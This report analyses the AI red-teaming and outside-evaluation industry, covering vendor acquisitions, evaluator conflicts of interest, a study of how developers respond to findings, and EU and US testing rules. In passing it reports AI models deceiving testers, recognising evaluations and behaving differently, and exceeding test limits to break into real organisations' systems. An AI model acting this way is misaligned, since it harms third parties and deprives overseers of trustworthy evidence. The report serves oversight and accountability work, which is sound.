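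Open code lets users investigate why a tool's results have changed. Suppose an insurer runs the version of Promptfoo from before the purchase on its chatbot several times and finds about 30 flaws, while a later version finds about 18. Its engineers can compare the code and might find that the new version leaves out a whole family of attacks, or that its judge no longer flags harmless answers by mistake. If the code were closed, they would see only that the number had fallen.

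Zscaler, a security company, bought SPLX in November 2025, according to Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*. Zscaler does not compete with OpenAI to build leading models, so it has less reason to favour one. But outsiders still cannot check SPLX's scores for GPT-5, because the attacks and the scoring formula are secret. For someone who wants to repeat a test, an open tool is better than a secret one, even if the open tool's owner is less neutral.

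Promptfoo's code is open, but the tool uses specialised models to write attacks. If those models run on the company's own servers, reading the code will not reveal how they behave or when they change. The code also does not show which attacks the team considered and decided not to build, and publishing it does not make anyone's test results public. More than 248 people have contributed to the project. Outsiders could copy it and develop it separately, as open-source licences allow, but they would have to keep up with new attacks without Promptfoo's paid staff.

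### Where the other testing companies went

Most buyers of AI red-teaming companies have been security companies rather than AI developers. The table lists eight purchases, with dates of announcement.

| Company | Buyer | Date | Price the buyer announced | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | – | About $500 million |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | – | $650–700 million |
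| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | – | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | – |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | – | About $300 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | – | – |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | – | – |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | – | – |

Only F5 announced a firm price. CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025) cites the Israeli newspaper Calcalist for the Lakera figure. For Protect AI, *A Decade of Strategic Acquisitions Reinforcing Cybersecurity Dominance*, from the buyer, Palo Alto Networks, gives an "estimated" range, while *M&A Annual Review 2025*, from Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised on the purchase, gives $700 million. KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs* reported that Protect AI had itself bought SydeLabs,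 a specialist in automated red teaming.

There seems to be no reliable public count of red-teaming vendors or of what customers spend on red teaming. The closest substitute is the total paid to buy AI security start-ups. The market-research firm Forrester reported in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* that eight security vendors spent "upwards of $2.0 billion" on these start-ups in 18 months. The prices it lists, several of which are estimates, add up to about $2.5 billion. Three of the eight start-ups seem to have been bought for monitoring or governance, and without them the total is about $1.9 billion.

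These sums are also a poor guide to the market for tests. A buyer pays for a company's staff, its customers and everything else it sells, so the price reflects hopes for future sales more than current spending on red teaming. Deal counts are just as unreliable. SecurityWeek tracked 426 cybersecurity deals in 2025, 13 of them involving AI companies. Kroll's *Cybersecurity Sector Update* (2025) counted 234 in the first nine months and called that a record, so the two sources evidently define a deal differently.

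According to Forrester, Check Point made its acquisition to add "guardrails", which are filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, and F5 made its acquisition to add defences to its security products. Red Hat, a software company, bought Chatterbox Labs in December 2025 for both model testing and guardrails. As a result, the company that finds the flaws now also sells many customers protection against them.

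### Who pays, and what else the tester sells

When a developer buys tests of its own model, its engineers want to hear about flaws while they can still fix them, but the company benefits if few of those flaws become public. A vendor hoping for another contract therefore has a reason to play down awkward findings, or to accept so little time and access that it finds few flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that because developers give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". These incentives favour published results that show too few flaws, as they do for auditors whose clients pay them.

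Reputation only partly corrects this. If attackers find an easy flaw that the vendor missed, the developer soon learns of it and can hire another vendor. The public usually can't tell whether the vendor was careless or had only three days for the test, so a vendor can keep a good reputation with developers while its published results reassure people too much.

A business that buys tests of its chatbot may want the report to list many flaws or few, depending on who places the order. A security team can use a long list to argue for a bigger budget, while a sales team that needs to satisfy a customer would prefer a short one. The vendor wants to show something for its fee, which can lead it to pad the report with trivial findings. Concern for its reputation discourages padding more than it discourages missing flaws, because the business's engineers can try each reported attack. A missed flaw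 may stay hidden for years, and businesses rarely see each other's reports, so a careless vendor can stay in business for a long time.

A vendor that sells the fix gains by reporting too many problems before the sale and too few afterward. Anaconda (2026) announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI and said that in two months Enkrypt AI had scanned 25,000 MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools) and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities, affecting 73% of the servers. Anaconda recommended Enkrypt AI's guardrails but did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many anyone else had confirmed. Such claims can be accurate, and the servers' owners could check them if they received the details. Checking whether the product still works against new attacks is harder, so a customer should have a different company test it.

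Specialists in misalignment can have this conflict too. Apollo Research promotes its monitoring product, Watcher, on its website, and its work inside OpenAI includes assessing OpenAI's monitors. A finding that developers monitor their models badly would help Apollo sell Watcher. Such a finding may well be correct, but Apollo's reports should mention the product.

A vendor that seeks publicity has an incentive to overstate the failures it finds, because failures attract press coverage. The developer can object, as OpenAI did over GPT-5, and security professionals may think less of a vendor that exaggerates, but potential customers may remember only that the vendor broke a famous model.

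As Promptfoo's owner, OpenAI has several of these motives. When the software tests an agent on Frontier, OpenAI gains if the results attribute failures to the customer's settings rather than to the model. When a customer compares OpenAI's model with a competitor's, OpenAI gains if the competitor's fails more often. But a customer that suffers a serious breach may leave Frontier, so OpenAI also has a good reason to make the tests effective.

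Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that leading developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support the field. Paying testers through the fund instead of directly would make them less dependent on a particular client, provided that the fund rather than the developer chose them. Developers would still control testers' access to their systems.

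### What testing costs

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. In the new version, models would have to find and exploit zero-days, which are serious software flaws that nobody has published and that the software's maker has had no time to fix. Canal said that to build the test responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

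At those prices, a benchmark of 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had tested a model. Publishing the questions would destroy much of what EquiStamp had paid for, so it has a stronger commercial reason for secrecy than the owners of most jailbreak collections. One leading developer dismissed the expense, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would mean searching for weaknesses in systems that people are using.

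Computing is another large expense, because harder tasks take models longer. Axios also reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers, and usage limits prevent large tests. These constraints especially weaken the results of tests that find no failures. By the rule of three, if a tester's time falls from three weeks to three days at the same number of attempts per day, the upper bound on the failure rate after such a test is seven times higher.

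Skilled staff are also expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes hiring depend partly on how much money METR can raise. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's staff at about 35 and doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models.

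Larger commercial firms could supply more testers. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, argues in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations focus on performance and leave out how much a model's answers vary or how often it writes insecure code.

### The dispute over evaluators' independence

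In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the evaluators that AI companies should let in, and compared the arrangement to government supervisors working inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

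Others raised the same doubts about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee left to join METR. Critics also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has financed much AI safety work. METR replied that it takes no money from the companies that build the most advanced models, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well qualified to test models.

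METR's account of its finances mostly supports the reply. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which Barnes had previously been willing to accept within limits. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges counts this as payment because tokens are what the companies sell. METR needs free access to run a test that a developer has agreed to, but free access for its other research is closer to a subsidy, which METR would have to replace if a developer took offence.

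Gyges's argument about indirect funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many share donors with one another and hire from the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust a charity called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies if investors in those companies had funded the charity.

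The follow-up, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the forum's standard, AEF-1, which Transluce intends to use at OpenAI. The standard covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the company or its direct competitors, but not jobs that ended last month, past consulting or offers of future work. Scientific journals commonly consider past interests, and *PNAS* counts those from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job.

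Ties to a competitor can also make a tester too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. By comparison, members of American cardiology guideline panels who have ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

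None of these critics shows that a personal or financial tie changed a particular finding. One evaluator on METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for this, so METR had apparently made it public. The assessment was followed by calls for regulation, which a tester trying only to please Anthropic would hardly want. But a finding that AI greatly speeds up a company's research may impress investors, and Bak-Coleman describes the assessment as coming before Anthropic's stock-market listing. It is therefore hard to say whether a biased evaluator would have overstated or understated the speedup.

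Asking evaluators about their ties over the previous four years would take little effort and exclude no one. Banning everyone with recent ties would worsen a staff shortage, because METR and similar groups already struggle to find enough people who understand how developers work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That would be more convincing than METR's own assurances, especially for assessments that nobody outside the developer can repeat.

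## What developers do with outside findings: 449 evaluation reports traced

A tester's independence matters little if nobody acts on the findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that developers had acted. For 86% of the serious findings they traced, they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

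### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The study covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and colleagues identified 1,120 distinct findings in them and then narrowed these down:

- 211 were adverse findings from tests of a model or developer that the report identified. Each might also be a credible safety hazard under leading developers' own safety frameworks, the documents in which they state which dangers they will guard against.
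- 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.
- 25 of those 179 had a specific and proportionate response on the public record. The other 154, or 86%, did not.

The team judged hazards by the developers' own frameworks, so a developer can't easily dismiss a finding as irrelevant. This also narrows the study. Meta's framework, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a finding that a model gives poor tax advice would not count.

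A finding counts as having a response only if the developer took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly said that the finding was the reason. Suppose a university team publishes a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the developer announces a new filter and credits the team's report, the finding has a response. If it adds the same filter without saying so, or announces "stronger safeguards" without mentioning the report, the finding stays among the 154 without a response.

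Evidence of government action was also limited. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Why 86% is not the share that developers ignored

The study counts fixes that developers made and also credited in public. If developers fixed a share *f* of the 179 problems and publicly credited a share *c* of those fixes, the study would find a response for *f* × *c* of them, which came to 25/179, or 14%. Very different behaviour could produce that figure:

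| Share of fixes that developers credit in public | Share of problems they would have fixed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 100% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 14% |

The true share could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%. For that reason, Casper and colleagues say only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond, which is a weaker claim than saying that they don't.

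Developers have several reasons to fix a problem without announcing it. An announcement draws attention to the flaw and may help attackers find a variation that still works. Three teams may report similar weaknesses, and the developer may credit one of them or none. A developer may also retrain its model on thousands of attacks from many sources, after which even its own engineers might struggle to tell which report led to which improvement.

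Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgement, for example when a developer answers a dangerous jailbreak with a new filter. Some of the 154 findings may have received a public response that the team considered too small, which is another reason it would be wrong to say that developers ignored 86% of findings. Developers also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

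Other errors make developers look better than they are. A developer can announce a fix that doesn't work, and a study of public statements can't confirm fixes such as the one OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5.

Retesting would help to distinguish developers who fixed a flaw without saying so from those who did nothing. A team could draw a random sample of the 154 findings and try the same attacks on the developers' current models. FAR.AI did this on a small scale when it tried an old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attack that still works is strong evidence that the developer didn't fix the flaw, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the developer may have blocked only that exact wording.

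### The findings that never became reports

The Belfer study provides little evidence about the commercial vendors that sell most red teaming, because their reports usually go only to the client. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party testing by the developer, second-party testing by contractors, and third-party testing by independent outsiders. It argues that policy debates concentrate on the first two and overlook the third, whereas the Belfer study largely lacks the second because contractors' work is confidential.

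Not all published evaluations fit neatly into these categories. METR labels 12 of the 15 evaluations on its list as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A partner can hear about a flaw early enough to fix it before the report appears, unlike a developer that first learns of it from a website.

Including vendors' work could raise or lower the 86%. A developer that pays for a test presumably wants to fix the problems it finds, particularly when the fix is cheap, so the rate of response to vendors may be higher. But clients can drop an awkward finding without anyone outside knowing. Developers' power to approve publications adds to the uncertainty, because the study can count only findings that testers were free to publish.

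### Two models that Apollo Research tested

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming. The model deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May. In the system card, Anthropic published Apollo's advice and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem.

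This is close to the kind of response Casper and colleagues looked for, with a named tester, a clear finding and a change to the model. The system card described some of the behaviour that worried Apollo. But the public never had access to the early version, so outsiders could not rerun the tests on it or measure how much the further training helped.

Apollo Research's work on Muse Spark, which Meta released in 2026, had a less clear-cut result. Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists tests for behaviours including sabotage, covert actions, deliberate underperformance and attempts by the model to copy itself out of Meta's control. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen, meaning that it often recognised when it was being tested. It identified scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated.

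Before publishing its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* in April 2026, Meta checked 20 evaluations for effects of the model's awareness of being tested. It found effects in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. The three were mainly outside evaluations whose materials were public, which Meta thinks may have contributed to the result. If so, that is a reason to keep some test questions private, since a model may recognise a test that was in its training data.

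Meta's follow-up relied partly on the model's written reasoning, but a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests can't rule this out.

Meta analysed the finding and published its analysis. The Belfer study does not count an investigation as a response, however, because it changes neither the model nor its safeguards. Developers may have investigated some of the 154 findings in a similar way and decided, rightly or wrongly, that no fix was necessary.

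The timing of a test also limits how a developer can respond to the findings. Apollo Research notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4, which left Anthropic time for more training. Muse Spark was nearly ready for launch when it was tested. At that stage a developer can add a filter or postpone the release, but retraining the model would be slow and expensive.

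### A vendor's score in two developers' reports

Irregular, the cybersecurity testing firm, owns a private set of hacking tasks called CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out an attack in several stages. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.4 system card that the model had an average success rate of 11% over 11 scenarios and solved five of them at least once.

Meta later put this result beside its own in the Muse Spark report and noted in a footnote that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of attempts. There must have been at least four per scenario, because with three, five successes would already be 5/33, or 15%, which is too high. There could also have been fifty. Solving five scenarios in four tries each is stronger evidence of the model's capability than solving them in fifty, but readers can't tell from the system card which happened.

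Muse Spark scored zero on a newer version of CyScenarioBench with ten scenarios. Irregular also gave the model a second private set of shorter tasks, on topics such as network security and finding flaws in code, according to *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. How much the zero means depends on the number of attempts at each scenario. Suppose a model has GPT-5.4's average success rate, with its successes spread evenly over the five scenarios it can solve, all of which are in the newer version. It would score zero about 25% of the time with one attempt at each scenario, and about once in a thousand tests with five.

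The test measured what GPT-5.4 could do, so there was no flaw for OpenAI to patch. Such a score should inform decisions about safeguards and release. Readers can't judge whether it did without knowing what score would have changed OpenAI's decisions.

Developers' summaries also leave out denominators when the finding is a flaw. Meta reports that an outside team of human red-teamers found "a handful of valid jailbreaks" in Muse Spark, and that it fixed most of them in its Meta AI product before launch. The summary omits the number of attempts and what the unfixed jailbreaks could do. When Meta introduced these reports, it promised to share how it tested its models, where the tests fell short and how it closed the gaps. A table listing each jailbreak's type and whether it was fixed would have fulfilled more of that promise without helping attackers much.

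Comparisons can be just as hard to interpret. Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of Sol it was compared with. This finding can help someone decide whether to replace an older model with Sol, but it is little help in judging whether either model is safe enough.

### Nine test runs that reached real people

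One recent case is much better documented publicly. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

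Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate report from the institute. Anthropic's report examines the most important run in detail and describes the other eight. Readers therefore know the number of runs, the task and the safeguard settings, and can compare the two organisations' accounts. The institute also no longer leaves the internet connected by default in its cyber tests.

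Outside scrutiny can also expose problems before the outsider has found anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, from January, beyond the three the company had disclosed in July after searching its cybersecurity test runs. The July search had missed a set of test records, which Anthropic noticed only while assembling material to share with METR. No METR report lists this discovery as a finding, so a study like Casper's would have trouble crediting METR with it.

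Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Catching all four is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of a search method. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

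A system card describes the tests of one model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length that its models, including unreleased ones, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

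Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Two others are that severe, undiscovered misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from less severe misalignment.

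METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

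So METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This difference will matter more as models improve. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage has to be made again for every stronger model, whereas good evidence about safeguards might carry over. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models get larger.

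METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, because the examples that changed METR's view were available only to confidential reviewers. Redactions can change the impression a document gives even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

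Two weeks later METR published the results of a deeper investigation, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research to a dangerous degree. One result was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The two rounds of work differed in what METR could see and what it could publish:

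| | October: misalignment | November: automated research |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any information that was not public |
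| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | In the assessment, most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR was better placed to make a judgement in November, but readers were less able to check it. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor speed up its own. But it could apply to almost any strong evidence on the subject, so the most important findings will often be the hardest to publish.

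METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another reviewer might therefore have reached a different view from the same material, and readers can't tell how much the two views would have differed.

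Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI might undermine human control, and developers rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can give a useful verdict on private books because other accountants would apply much the same rules. A reviewer of AI risk relies more on personal judgement, which others can challenge only if they see the evidence.

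METR's earlier reviews did lead to changes that outsiders can trace. During the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic both revised their drafts. In March 2026 METR published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and said it expected the public version to be updated to resemble the second. In May METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its case on automated research, and again published an original review and an updated one. Each pair came with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers can see where METR's opinion changed. These responses improved Anthropic's arguments, which is valuable but does not in itself make its models safer.

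Better contracts could make such responses easier to track. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns against relying on exit clauses, which let a developer reduce a public report to a statement that a review took place. It argues that detailed reports with public recommendations and published replies from the developer are more useful. OpenAI published such replies to its gpt-oss reviewers. If developers did this routinely, a future study could separate the findings they disputed from those they fixed and those they never answered.

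## Outside testing in European and American rules

In the cases so far, outsiders tested a model because its developer let them or because anyone could use it. The European Union (EU) now comes close to requiring outside tests of the most powerful models. California and New York require developers only to tell the public whether outsiders took part in testing.

### The European duty to test

The EU's 2024 AI Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", the most advanced general-purpose models, which could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (red teaming), according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The article does not require outsiders to do this testing.

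The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides for outside testing. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European technical standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. For each risk, qualified independent outsiders must test the model as well as the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions:

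- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk.
- The developer searched early for qualified testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

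The first exception will rarely cover a new flagship model, which normally scores higher than its predecessor, but it could cover many smaller or cheaper versions. Its weakness is that the earlier model may never have had an outside test. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the baseline if the developer has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

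The second exception prevents a shortage of testers from blocking a release. It could also reward a half-hearted search, although the developer has to justify the lack of outside testers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### Who may test, and with what access

Outside testers need expertise in the particular risk, experience evaluating models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. The Code suggests what counts as expertise, such as holding a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years. It does not set up a body to accredit testers. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

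A tester is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and if the developer does not control its conclusions. The Code does not say how much income from one developer makes a tester dependent. A vendor with fifty clients would probably qualify as independent, but one that earns most of its revenue from a single developer probably should not.

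The definition also covers only ties to the developer whose model is being tested. Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, could not count as independent when testing an OpenAI model, but it might when testing one from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, unless its conflict-of-interest policy ruled that out.

The Code calls for more access than most of the arrangements in earlier sections. Testers should get adequate computing power and engineering support, and where appropriate the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as enough for most tests, whereas some testers told Axios they now get only days. Developers also need permission to store or analyse a tester's prompts and the model's answers, which would help a company like Gray Swan keep its questions private.

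Once a model is on the market, the developer must give suitable outsiders free access to study it, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It may not retaliate against them for publishing findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This limit would have prevented the open-ended approval power in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, but it applies only to research on released models. The Code sets no deadline for publishing results of pre-release tests.

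### What the AI Office sees

By the time a model goes on the market, its developer must normally send the AI Office a Model Report, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. Among other things, it contains:

- all evaluation results that help in understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how each test worked and how it was scored
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
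- the access, time and other resources that outside testers had
- the outside testers' own reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow
- the reasons for choosing those testers, and whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model.

Five samples are too few to rule out frequent scoring errors. If a reviewer found no errors in five random transcripts, up to 45% of the rest could still contain one, at 95% confidence. The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, so the value of this rule depends on how often it does.

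The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it need not name the outside testers or state how long they worked.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate this by having a third party reproduce the test or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the materials, so a secret test can meet the requirement. The Code also mentions the use of publicly available interfaces, standards and tools as possible evidence, but this is weaker because a second team could use the same interface and still not have the prompts.

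Developers do not have to fix every flaw a tester finds. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves, which include a safety margin. Otherwise they must add safeguards or restrict the model, then assess it again.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

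The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

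In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office had asked developers about external evaluation, among other subjects. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover what happens during testing. If they are right, the Office would have trouble acting on the kind of failure that outside testers now want to study inside companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

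The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office run its own tests when a developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the developer's employees can use, so it can compel the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised outside assessors. It can also make the developer turn off logging so that the developer doesn't see the test questions.

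The Commission chooses the experts for such a test, and the developer can only raise objections. When it checks their independence, the Commission considers contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is broader than the Code's definition, though 12 months is short by the standards of scientific journals.

The Office has already hired contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, with five of its six parts covering particular risks. FAR.AI leads the group that won the first part, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), describes three years of work, including building tests and red teaming models. The other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors.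 The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act*, calls for new evaluation tools "private to the Commission", so outsiders will not be able to rerun these tests either.

The budget is small for the job. At the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted, a single benchmark of 20 unpublished software flaws would use roughly a tenth to a fifth of it. The contractors also work for companies the Commission regulates or have tested their models. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. The rules do not automatically exclude SecureBio from testing Astra for the Commission, but the Commission would have to consider any contract between SecureBio and OpenAI.

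### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose whether outside evaluators were involved, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer can include all of this in a system card and may make necessary redactions.

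The developer must also publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. SB 53 does not require outside testing, so a developer can meet the disclosure rule by reporting no outside involvement. However, developers must follow their published plans, which gives them a reason to keep promises about outside testing vague. A developer that promised an outside test of every new model would break the law by skipping one.

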